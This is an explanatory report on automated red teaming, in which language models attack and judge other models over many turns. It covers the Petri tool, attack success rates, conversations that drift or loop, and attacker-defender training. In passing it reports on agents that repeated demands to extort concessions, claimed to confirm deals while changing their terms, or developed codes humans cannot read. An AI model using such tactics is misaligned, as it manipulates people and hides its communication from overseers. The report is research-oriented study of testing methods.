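# Degenerate dynamics when language models red-team each other over many turns

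## How one language model tests another in conversation

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Developers of language models (programs that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) first relied on people, who typed in difficult requests and noted the responses. People are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of the work to other language models. An early large example is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which one model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot at the AI company DeepMind. A classifier, a smaller program that sorts text into categories, flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers as offensive.

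Each of those tests was one question and one answer. Automated red teaming is now often a conversation between two models, sometimes thirty exchanges long, with no person involved. In a conversation that long, the models may wander off the subject, repeat themselves or end up trading compliments, which makes the result of the test hard to interpret.

### Attacker, target and judge

One model, the attacker, plays the user and tries to draw out some unwanted behaviour from the model under test, the target. A third model, or sometimes a person, acts as judge and scores the target's replies. A turn is one attacker message and the target's reply.

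Petri is an open-source tool for this kind of testing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses it, and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it. In Petri, the attacker is called the auditor. Any suitable model can fill any role. In one example from Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 audits GPT-5 mini while Claude Opus 4.6 judges.

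An attacker gets its objective from its prompt, the instructions it reads before the conversation starts. In Petri, which calls the attacker the auditor, the objective is a short paragraph, and the tool comes with more than 170 of them. In one, the running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor has to play a user near the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support irrational plans. The auditor invents the details, writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot's operator would normally supply) and sends a first message. The target replies, the auditor responds, and so on. The target sees only its own instructions, its tools and the conversation, and nobody tells it that the user is a model or that this is a test.

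Perez and colleagues write such a conversation as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where x is an attacker message and y a target reply. The attacker draws its next message from a probability distribution that depends on everything so far:

p(xᵢ | x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

Whatever either model writes becomes part of the input for everything both write afterwards. The attacker's objective stays in its prompt but makes up a shrinking share of its input. In *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming*, for example, Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2024) placed the objective at the start of the attacker's prompt at every turn. If the objective takes 200 words and each turn adds another 200, the objective is half of the attacker's input after one turn and about 3% after thirty.

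The two models read slightly different text. A Petri auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point, and the abandoned branch stays in the auditor's context but not the target's. On long audits, Petri by default condenses the auditor's history to make room, which loses some accuracy, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*. Petri also doesn't show the auditor a running count of the turns it has used by default.

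Every such test needs a stopping rule. In Petri, a conversation runs until the auditor ends it or it reaches the turn limit, normally 30. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small study of three commercial models, stopped each conversation as soon as the attack succeeded, the attacker declined twice in a row to write a test message, or ten turns had passed.

### How testers compute a success rate

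The usual summary of a series of tests is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the judge finds that the target misbehaved:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

ADVERSA counted each whole conversation as one attempt. Three judge models scored each reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and an attack succeeded if the median score reached 4, meaning at least two judges gave a 4 or a 5. Owiredu-Ashley tested five objectives against each of three targets, with one conversation per pairing. Attacks succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, an attack success rate of 26.7%. The other 11 conversations ran to the tenth turn.

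Judges differ in how much of the conversation they read. ADVERSA's judges saw the objective and the latest reply, but not the earlier conversation. The judge in Kour and colleagues' experiments scored the latest reply using the whole exchange as context. Petri's judge reads the complete transcript at the end and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions.

Results also depend on whether they are counted by message or by conversation. For its tests with simulated users, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, which was 91.3% in conversations about self-harm. That figure can't be compared directly with an ASR counted by conversation. If ten conversations run for 20 turns each and the target gives one bad reply in each of five conversations, the ASR is 50% even though 97.5% of the replies are fine.

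### Why testers use many turns

Besides asking single questions, Perez and colleagues used each of several methods to generate 4,000 conversations of up to eight turns (they write "16 turns" because they count each message separately). With every method designed to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. An offensive reply also made later ones more likely.

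That chatbot is obsolete, but developers have seen similar trouble in widely used products. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The model might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. A single-question test would miss that later answer. A fixed script of many messages can't adjust to what the target has just said. OpenAI's simulated users respond to the target's replies, so each conversation can develop differently.

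It is less clear how many turns a test should run. Kour and colleagues found that additional turns added little after the third or fourth, and advised testers to keep conversations fairly short. In ADVERSA, three of the four successes came on the first turn and the fourth on the second, while scores in the remaining conversations settled near refusal by turns six to ten. Both results are weak evidence against long tests, because Kour and colleagues used models from 2023 and stopped at five turns, and Owiredu-Ashley ran each pairing once, with an attacker trained only on single messages. Flat scores late in a conversation could equally mean that the target had become more cautious or that the attacker had stopped producing new approaches.

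### Four ways a conversation can stop testing

Suppose the target is a cooking assistant whose operator has told it never to recommend a brand of cookware, and the attacker's goal is to get it to name one.

The attacker asks which frying pan to buy. The target declines to name a brand but explains how to season cast iron, and the attacker asks about oils instead of pressing the point. By the tenth turn the two are comparing ways to store rye bread. The attacker pursued its assigned objective only in the first turn, so the other nine don't test whether the target would name a brand. Owiredu-Ashley saw attackers gradually give up their objective like this in trial runs and coined the term "attacker drift" for it.

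In a repetitive loop, the subject never changes. The attacker asks for a brand, the target offers a list of features to look for instead, the attacker says a list doesn't help and asks again, and the target repeats the list. Turn 25 reads like turn 5 with a word or two changed. Every turn is on-task, so a tester who only counts on-task turns will miss the loop.

Repeating a request can sometimes help an attacker. Kour and colleagues compared an attacker model with a script that answered every reply with the same fixed sentence, both starting from the same plain request. They recorded the highest harmfulness score in each five-turn conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Against Mixtral, an open model, the script averaged 1.46 and the attacker model 2.23, compared with 1.21 for asking once. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the script averaged 1.26 and the attacker model 1.23, compared with 1.03 for asking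 once. Part of the script's small gain over asking once may come from taking the highest of five scores instead of a single score.

Mutual accommodation is harder to spot because the models still appear to be discussing pans. The attacker starts out curt and the target formal. Over a dozen turns, the attacker's messages grow longer and more polite, the target's grow chattier, and both models come to agree that keeping brands out of cooking advice is sensible, so the attacker no longer opposes the target. Accommodation can also weaken the target's resistance. If the target has picked up the attacker's tone and opinions, it may be closer to naming a brand than it was at the start.

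The conversation can also collapse into an exchange of pleasantries. For example, the attacker and target thank each other and wish each other happy cooking, and six turns later their messages have shrunk to "Take care!" and a smiling face. None of these messages contains a request, so the target has nothing to refuse, and a judge will mark every reply as safe.

A single conversation can go through several of these patterns, for example from a loop to politeness and then to farewells. The names describe what a reader finds in the transcript, not what caused it.

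### Changing weights and a changing transcript

The cause of degenerate dynamics depends first on whether the models change. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how likely the model is to write each next word. In some studies, researchers use the outcome of the models' exchanges to update the weights of one or both models. In others, the weights stay fixed throughout the conversation and only the transcript changes.

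Perez and colleagues did both. In one experiment they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward was high when the classifier judged the chatbot's answer offensive. To keep the attacker from settling on a single question, they added a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. With the weakest penalty they tried, the attacker drew offensive answers over 40% of the time, up from 3.7% before training, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. This kind of narrowing in a trained attacker is called mode collapse. Because it results from changes to the weights, it would recur in every new test. With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied and difficult as those of paid human testers.

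Their multi-turn conversations involved no such training. The chatbot gave more offensive replies at the eighth turn than at the first, but its weights were the same at both. Only its input text had changed, and a new conversation began without that text.

An attacker model may repeat itself because of its training or because of the current conversation. If training on earlier exchanges taught it to favour a particular line, the remedy is a different reward or a stronger penalty. If a model with fixed weights starts to repeat itself at turn 20, the cause must involve what it has read since turn 1, and the tester can shorten the conversation, start a new one or rewrite the instructions. To distinguish the two causes, the tester can open a new conversation and check whether the repetition is still there. Because the causes differ, findings from studies that train the attacker need further argument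 before they can be applied to studies that keep its weights fixed, and vice versa.

A study that trains a model only before the test does not count as one with changing weights. Owiredu-Ashley trained ADVERSA's attacker on 10,724 examples beforehand but did not update its weights while it talked to the targets, so only the transcript changed.

The word "self-play" can refer to training or to conversation without training. In machine learning it commonly means training a system on the results of its contests with itself, as developers have done with programs for chess and Go. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use it for debates between two instances of one model, with no training. This report uses "self-play training" for updating models' weights on the outcome of their exchanges with each other, and "same-model conversation" for two copies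 of one model talking with their weights fixed.

### When a long test finds no failure

In one 30-turn conversation with the cooking assistant, the attacker might try a new approach at every turn. In another, it might try four times and then talk about bread. If neither conversation produces a brand name, both count as failed attacks and lower the ASR by the same amount.

Anthropic acknowledged when it launched Petri that relying on current AI systems as auditors limits how effective the tests can be, and Meridian Labs says a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits. Petri's judge therefore also rates the audit. One score flags audits in which the auditor never set up a coherent scenario, and another flags conversations that got stuck in loops. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to check these scores first, because a looping transcript "may not have reached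 the interesting part of the scenario". An attack success rate alone includes no such check. When any long test finds no failure, someone still has to establish whether the target resisted the auditor's attempts or the auditor stopped testing it effectively.

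## Experiments with agents trained by talking to each other, 2016 to 2020

Conversations between models went wrong well before anyone used them for red teaming. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers built small dialogue programs and trained them by having them talk to each other. Some repeated themselves within a few messages, and others got better at their task while their English deteriorated. These programs were far less capable than today's chatbots, but they and their tasks were simple enough for researchers to measure what went wrong, sometimes word by word.

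### Two chatbots that kept saying goodbye

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on about 80 million examples from film and television subtitles to predict the next line of dialogue from the previous two. They then had two copies of the network talk to each other. In one conversation, the first speaker asked where the second was going, and the second said it was going to the restroom. The first replied "See you later," the second said the same, and both kept repeating it. In another, the conversation began with a question about age, and within a few lines the speakers were repeatedly telling each other that they didn't know what they were talking about.

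Li and colleagues blamed the training objective. A network trained to produce likely lines will favour vague ones such as "I don't know", which fit after almost anything, and nothing in the objective discourages repetition. Short memory made this worse, because the network read at most the previous two messages. In these examples it also always chose its top-scoring reply, so once both speakers had said "See you later", each new reply had the same input as the last one and came out the same.

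Neither copy's weights changed while this was going on. Training came in afterwards, as the cure. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward made up of three parts:

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

The first part, r₁, was higher when the message was unlikely to draw a dull response, which they estimated from a list of eight phrases such as "I have no idea". The second discouraged repetition by comparing each message with the same speaker's previous one:

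r₂ = −log cos(h, h′)

Here h and h′ are the lists of numbers the network uses to represent the two messages, and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. Two identical messages have a cosine of 1, so r₂ is 0. If the cosine is 0.5, r₂ is about 0.69. The third part, r₃, rewarded messages that fitted what came before, since otherwise a speaker could earn points with nonsense, as long as it was new. During training, the two copies exchanged two messages at first and up to five later.

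The researchers started conversations from 1,000 opening messages and counted the messages before one agent used a dull phrase or repeated more than 80% of the words in its previous message. Conversations averaged 2.68 messages with the plain network, 3.40 with a version that reranked its candidate replies to avoid generic ones, and 4.48 with the version that used the new rewards, which is still only a little over two exchanges.

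Some of that gain may not reflect better conversation, because the reward and the test both used a list of eight dull phrases and both penalised repetition. Human judgements are better evidence. Judges who compared pairs of five-message conversations preferred the newly trained network's 72% of the time and the reranking version's 12% of the time. For single replies, the split was only 40% to 36%, so the new rewards improved the conversation as a whole more than the individual replies.

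Longer loops also remained. In one conversation, the speakers repeatedly asked each other's name and age, always answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". No speaker said the same thing twice in a row, so the repetition penalty didn't apply. The trained network also sometimes jumped to a less relevant subject. Li and colleagues described a trade-off between staying relevant and avoiding repetition.

### Negotiators that repeated a demand

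Repetition achieved nothing in Li and colleagues' conversations, but it can help an agent in a negotiation. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues set up a bargaining game in which two agents divide books, hats and balls. Each agent has its own private values for the items. In one round, the only book was worth nine points to one agent and nothing to the other. The agents discuss the split in English, and then each enters the deal it thinks they have made. If the entries don't match, both get nothing.

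The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators and then practised against another model, with their points as the reward. They bargained much better after this practice, but they also learned to repeat the same demand until the other side accepted, which Yarats and Lewis (2018) call an extortion tactic in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*. This worked partly because, under the rules of the game, an agent that holds out against a stubborn partner risks ending up with nothing, so even a poor deal is an improvement.

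Training agents by having them talk to each other could also damage their language. Yarats and Lewis note that an agent can earn a high reward by finding strings of uninterpretable words that were absent from its partner's training data. They attributed this to the agent's design, in which the same weights determined what it asked for and how it worded the request. Any update that improved its bargaining could therefore also garble its English.

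Their solution was to have one part of the model pick one of 50 learned codes, each standing for a message's likely effect on the negotiation, and another part turn that code into words. Reinforcement learning then changed only the part that picked the code. With this design, 1% of dialogues contained a repeated message, compared with 12% for a model that followed the earlier method. The count includes any repeated message, not only demands that the partner gave in to, so it doesn't measure how often extortion succeeded.

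Yarats and Lewis also tested their agents in 1,415 conversations with people recruited online. Their model averaged 5.42 points before reinforcement learning and 6.26 after it, while its partners' rating of its language fell only from 3.68 to 3.60 out of 5. Human negotiators averaged 6.64 points and a language rating of 3.85. Practising with a model therefore helped the agent negotiate with people. Agents that planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation sometimes claimed to be confirming a deal while changing its terms. Yarats and Lewis found this tactic effective against their models but expected it to frustrate people.

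An agent can also learn to repeat itself when repetition has no effect on its partner at all. Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, later analysed this for booking assistants. They define a loop as a conversation in which the same situation and the same action recur:

(sₜ, aₜ) = (sₜ₊ₙ, aₜ₊ₙ) for some n > 0

Suppose an assistant earns one point for every move that a human expert might have made. Serving the user in eight turns earns eight points. Asking "Would you like to try this restaurant?" until the conversation reaches a 40-turn limit earns 40, because each repetition looks reasonable by itself. When Shimoyama and colleagues learned the reward from expert conversations alone, such loops became more common as training went on. A large penalty for repeating a move in the same state (what the user has asked for, what the database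 holds and what the two sides last did) made loops rarer, and the assistant completed more bookings.

### How two agents can swap the meanings of words

Language drift, the loss of ordinary form or meaning when agents train on task reward, can be harder to spot in a transcript than a loop. Researchers often study it with a Lewis game, named after the philosopher David Lewis, who described such games in 1969. A speaker sees an object and sends a word, a listener reads the word and picks an object, and both get a point if the listener picks correctly. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, lists several variants, including some in which the listener must reconstruct the object or can ask for more information before choosing.

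Suppose there are two objects, a bowl and a saucer. The speaker and listener begin by using the English words and end up with the meanings reversed:

| | Word sent for the bowl | Listener picks | Word sent for the saucer | Listener picks | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | "bowl" | bowl | "saucer" | saucer | 1 |
| After | "saucer" | bowl | "bowl" | saucer | 1 |

A person who joined the second pair as a listener would get every round wrong, but the pair loses no points. The same holds for any number of words. If s(o) is the word the speaker sends for object o, and r is the listener's rule for turning words into objects, the pair scores whenever r(s(o)) = o. This equation still holds under any relabelling of the speaker's words that the listener undoes. With five objects and five words, 5! = 120 codes earn full points, and only one of them is English.

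A pair that already plays perfectly in English has no reason to switch, because they would lose points if only one of them changed. Drift can begin where the agents still make mistakes. Suppose the speaker has wrongly learned to call both objects "saucer". The listener can only guess, and is right about half the time. The speaker can go back to saying "bowl" for bowls, or it can start saying "bowl" for saucers while the listener learns to follow. Both lead to full points. The listener's memory of English favours going back, but the game does not reinforce that memory as long as the speaker never says "bowl".

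Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) ran a larger version of the game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. Each object had five properties with five possible values each, giving 3,125 possible objects, and the speaker described an object in five words. They taught the agents the correct words for only ten objects, because with more examples the agents solved the whole game in the intended language, leaving nothing to study. After this training, the speaker chose the right word about 65% of the time for objects it hadn't seen, and the listener recovered about 65% of the properties.

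The agents then practised together on 30 more objects with only the task reward. Both scores went up, but by the end the listener recovered more properties than the speaker named correctly, so some wrong words led to the right result. Lu and colleagues followed one property value through training and saw an incorrect word gradually replace the correct one. They also trained a pair from scratch, with no examples of the language, and its language score was close to zero, but it did only slightly worse at the task.

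### When "punk" came to mean "child"

Real sentences drift too. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, had one agent translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. Both had first learned to translate from a collection of TED talks. They then practised together on captions of photographs. The first agent's reward was the probability that the second agent gave to the correct German caption after reading the English:

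R = log p(German caption | English message)

The quality of the English mattered only through its effect on the German. People had written captions for the same photographs in all three languages, so Lee and colleagues could check the English separately. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. During practice, the German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

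One garbled message repeated the word "table" six times in a row and left out the old man in the photograph, but the second agent still produced the German for "man". The first agent had no incentive to end its messages and tended to repeat the same word until the researchers capped its messages at the length of the French. It also dropped many of the small grammatical words that its partner didn't need. One trained pair used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions. Nothing in the training data linked those two words, so the agents must have settled on the new meaning while practising together.

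### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

"Table table table" and "punk" are different failures, so a check for one can miss the other. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides language drift into three kinds.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. A separate language model can detect it by calculating how probable the message is as English. In semantic drift, the words stop matching the thing they describe. One of Lazaridou and colleagues' agents, for example, called the ground a "tree". Detecting this requires comparing the message with the thing itself, for example by calculating how probable the message is as a caption for the picture. In pragmatic drift, the message is fluent and true, but the partner infers something from it that a person wouldn't. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate this by subtracting the speaker's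 success rate with human listeners from its success rate with its training partner.

They studied all three with a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. On the harder pairs of scenes, agents that invented their own code succeeded 98% of the time with each other. People given the same messages were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

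The more surprising result came from a speaker that couldn't write bad English, because it could only choose among captions that people had written for the scene. In one round it chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess which one was meant, but the trained listener got it right. Training had apparently given the sentence a more specific meaning for the pair, perhaps that the hat was yellow, or even that the picture was slightly darker.

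Lazaridou and colleagues then varied how much of each agent the training could change:

| Parts that training could change | Success with training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's vision network | 96% | 88% |

The more the two agents could adapt to each other, the better they did together and the worse the speaker did with people. The drop with people was a modest four percentage points, but someone who saw only the middle column would have concluded that the speaker was getting better at communicating. Checks for grammar and truthfulness wouldn't have caught the problem either, because every caption was an accurate description written by a person.

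### Ways to keep the agents' English intact

One remedy is to keep the reward from changing the part of the agent that generates text, as Yarats and Lewis did with their negotiator. Lazaridou and colleagues similarly froze a network that had learned to caption pictures, used it to generate 20 captions, and trained only the choice among them. People picked the right scene 86% of the time with their best version, 78% with the frozen network's ordinary captions, and 62% when the reward could change the whole network. This method is limited because its output can never be better than the best of the 20 captions.

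Lee and colleagues let the weights change but added terms to the reward. The first was the probability of the message according to a language model trained on ordinary English, with a weight β:

R = log p(German caption | English message) + β log p(English message)

The language model made the messages more fluent but did not guarantee that they were accurate. The agent left out details such as the colour of a jacket and added stray quotation marks, apparently because they are common in the language model's training text. A second term therefore rewarded messages that a separate network could match to the right photograph, a method called visual grounding. Visual grounding did little without the language model, but the two together restored much of the lost English.

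Both terms depend on outside resources, and visual grounding only works for things that can be photographed. Lu and colleagues proposed an alternative, seeded iterated learning, which borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A copy of the agent, the "teacher", practises the task with a partner for a while and drifts a little. The teacher then writes example messages, and the original agent, the "student", briefly learns to imitate them. The improved student is then copied to make the next teacher. In the translation game, each teacher practised for 4,000 steps and each student imitated it for 200.

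In theory, a student that imitates its teacher only briefly learns the regular patterns but not the teacher's oddities. The results fit that explanation, because in most cycles a separate language model rated the student's English as more natural than its teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycles partway through training and continued with the task reward alone, the English soon deteriorated, even after 60,000 steps of successful training. The method therefore limited drift while it ran but did not remove the cause.

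A simpler option is to keep showing the agents examples of human language while they practise. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) call this supervised self-play in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*. They found that agents should learn from human examples before they practise with each other. In a small game with ten words, agents that first learned four of the correct words found sensible uses for other words through practice. Agents that practised first invented a complete code. Teaching them the same four words afterwards corrected those words but left some objects with two names, so the code no longer worked.

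Once practice had begun, alternating it with training on human examples helped. Each round of practice usually made the agents slightly worse at the human language, but the next round of human examples more than made up for it. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the examples rule out private codes, while practice rules out language that is no use for the task.

Both the added reward terms and the two kinds of training were tried on the translation game. The figures below are BLEU scores, and comparisons are safest within one study, because the two used slightly different set-ups:

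| Study | Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Before practising together | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| | Task reward only | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| | With visual grounding | 26.23 | 14.20 |
| | With a language model | 26.88 | 21.63 |
| | With both | 27.87 | 23.65 |
| Lu and colleagues | Before practising together | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| | Task reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 |
| | Supervised self-play, low weight on human examples | 27.43 | 19.16 |
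| | Supervised self-play, medium weight | 27.35 | 29.73 |
| | Supervised self-play, high weight | 24.64 | 30.84 |
| | Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 |

Methods that protected the English did not always make the German worse. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, every added term improved both. Supervised self-play had to compromise between the two when the weight on human examples was high, while seeded iterated learning got the best German score with almost no loss of English. People who compared the English captions clearly preferred both of these methods to training on task reward alone, but they made too few comparisons to show which of the two was better.

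Those scores also come from each run's best point. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained agents for longer and found that the English of those trained with supervised self-play suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Giving human examples more weight only delayed the collapse. At around the same time, the task reward and the human examples began to push the model's weights in opposite directions. This conflict may have caused the collapse, but the researchers showed only that the two coincided. Agents trained with seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but they were worse at predicting what people write. Adding human examples to the teacher's training avoided the collapse and reduced that weakness.

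### What carries over to red teaming

The most useful lesson for red teaming is that two models trained together can succeed with each other in ways that don't carry over to other partners. If a developer trains an attacker against one target, a rising success rate may partly reflect quirks of that target. Lazaridou and colleagues also tested their speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. The speakers' success rate with that listener predicted how well people would do as listeners, but their success rate with their training partner did not. A tester can likewise try a trained attacker on targets that had no part in its training, and have people read some of the messages.

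Gains made with a training partner can still partly carry over to people. Yarats and Lewis's negotiator did better against people after practising with a model, and Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, found the same with more recent language models in the bargaining game from *Deal or No Deal?*. After training on their own games, the models scored 14 to 17 times as high as before when playing each other, but only 2.5 to 6 times as high when playing with people.

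Private codes are less likely to be a problem in red teaming. The two players in a Lewis game share a reward, so both gain from a code that only they understand. An attacker and a target have opposing goals, and a target trained to resist gains nothing from a code that makes the attacker's requests clearer. The negotiation game is a closer comparison because its players compete as well as cooperate. Its agents learned to wear their partners down by repeating a demand or to confuse them with unreadable text, and a trained attacker could do either. But repeating a demand worked in a game where both players scored zero if they failed to agree, while a target usually loses nothing by refusing the same request again.

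Most of these results also depend on changing weights. "Punk" came to mean "child" over many rounds of training, but a 30-turn test between two models with fixed weights involves no training. Such models might still develop odd conventions within a single transcript, but these experiments provide no evidence of it. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and Lowe and colleagues listed the lack of pretraining on large amounts of text as a limitation. A model pretrained on much of the internet has learned ordinary English far more thoroughly than one that learned it from TED talks.

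The loops in Li and colleagues' subtitle conversations are the closest match to an ordinary red-teaming run because they appeared while the weights were fixed. But that network's input was limited to the last two messages. A current model's input is the whole transcript, which grows with every message, so the input never repeats exactly and nothing forces the model to loop. It may loop anyway, which would have to be tested. The trade-off Li and colleagues found when they penalised repetition may well persist. An attacker that loses reward for repeating a request can avoid the penalty by finding a new approach or by changing the subject, so a tester using this penalty also needs to check that the attacker is still pursuing its objective.

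## Experiments that train attacker and defender models together

Since those early experiments, researchers have trained much larger language models against each other. One model, the attacker, learns to draw out harmful answers, and the other, the defender, learns to withhold them. Researchers disagree about whether a defender that keeps learning can prevent mode collapse in the attacker, the narrowing of its output to a few kinds of attack.

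### The training loop

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses a typical version of the loop. In each iteration, the attacker reads 96 harmful requests from a public benchmark, one at a time, and writes 16 messages for each, all meant to get the defender to answer the request. The defender replies once to each of these 1,536 attacks, and a judge model marks each reply 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Tava then adjusts the attacker's weights to make successful attacks more likely and failed ones less likely.

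Tava also trains the defender after every second iteration. It uses attacks that succeeded to train the defender to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it gave. Other examples train the defender to prefer a real answer over a refusal when the request is harmless, because otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

How much an attack counts in the attacker's training depends on how the other 15 attacks on the same request did. In this method, called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), attack i gets the weight

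Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its mark, r̄ is the average mark in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request.

Training therefore works best when the two models are fairly evenly matched. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a defender soon dominated an attacker with no previous training, because blocking weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. So they trained the attacker alone before training the two together.

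### Why a reward for success narrows the attacks

This formula doesn't reward an attack for being different. Suppose an attacker starts out using two approaches equally often, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time. If each update multiplied the ratio of the better approach to the worse one by 60/50, the better approach would make up 90% of attacks after 12 updates and 99% after 24. Real updates don't follow such a neat rule, but they also lead the attacker to give up an approach that still works half the time because another works slightly better.

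Tava's records look much like this. In one run, 83% to 88% of the attacks in the last four iterations began with the same four words. Over the last six iterations, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the rest 52%. From the first iteration onwards, successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general. A new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded.

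These are correlations. Tava didn't change the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped, or measure whether an update made a given attack more likely. The training penalised the attacker for moving away from its starting behaviour, a remedy that helped Perez and colleagues, but it used only one penalty strength. A stronger penalty might have preserved more variety.

### One model playing both sides

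A defender that learns could instead push the attacker to vary its attacks, because once the defender blocks the attack it uses most, the attacker has to find another. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*.

In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles with the same weights. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the new version. The attacker wins if it gets the defender to answer harmfully or to refuse a harmless request. It also earns reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Both roles reason privately before they write. Liu and colleagues trained five open models this way, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 14 billion weights each.

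They motivate the method with a theorem that every answer is safe at equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing its strategy. Suppose some prompt still got an unsafe answer at equilibrium. An attacker that sent only that prompt would win every time, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But then the defender could improve its score by refusing everything, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

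The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches this point. It also provides no incentive for the attacker to vary its prompts, since an attacker can play well by repeating one winning prompt forever. Pressure towards variety can only come from the defender learning to block that prompt.

To measure variety, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each kind of training into 35 tactics. They summarised the result with entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of attacks that use a given tactic. The quantity 2ᴴ is an effective number of tactics, so an attacker that split its attacks evenly among four tactics would have an H of 2 and an effective number of 4.

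| After 190 to 200 training steps | Trained jointly | Attacker trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the commonest tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Entropy, H | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Effective number of tactics | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The jointly trained attacker's attacks were also 17.8% more diverse than those of the attacker trained alone, measured by comparing sentence meanings. The attacker trained alone also strayed from its assignment, as only about 60% of its rewritten requests kept the harmful or harmless character of the original.

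The advantage of joint training was smaller on harmless requests, where the entropies work out to 4.9 effective tactics against 3.3. More importantly, jointly trained models without the private reasoning step produced the least diverse attacks of all, less diverse even than those of the attacker trained alone. This suggests that joint training wasn't enough without the reasoning, although Liu and colleagues credit the diversity to joint training "rather than any particular training ingredient".

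Sharing weights between the roles caused another problem. Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse harmful requests, and as the attacker it refused to write 25% of a sample of attacks. The Qwen models refused at most 0.11%. A Llama attacker's refusals could therefore partly explain a low success rate.

### A changing defender against a fixed one

Tava used Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini as the defender. One run updated the defender, one kept it fixed, and one updated it but halved the attacker's learning rate, which made each of the attacker's updates smaller. Each run lasted 24 iterations.

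After every iteration, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests that it hadn't trained on. A separate program turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Tava averaged the cosine distance between attacks on the same request. If d_b(u) is that average for request b after u updates, then

attack diversity retention = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

A score of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.5 means they have lost half their spread. The success rates in the table are against the original, untrained defender, and the attacker's success rate started at about 4%.

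| | Defender updated | Defender fixed | Defender updated, attacker learning rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retained at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success rate at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success rate at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Halfway through, updating the defender seemed to have preserved nearly all of the attacker's variety, but by the end it had made almost no difference. Tava concludes that updating the defender delays the narrowing by about six iterations but doesn't prevent it. The smaller updates delayed it further, partly because the attacker also improved more slowly.

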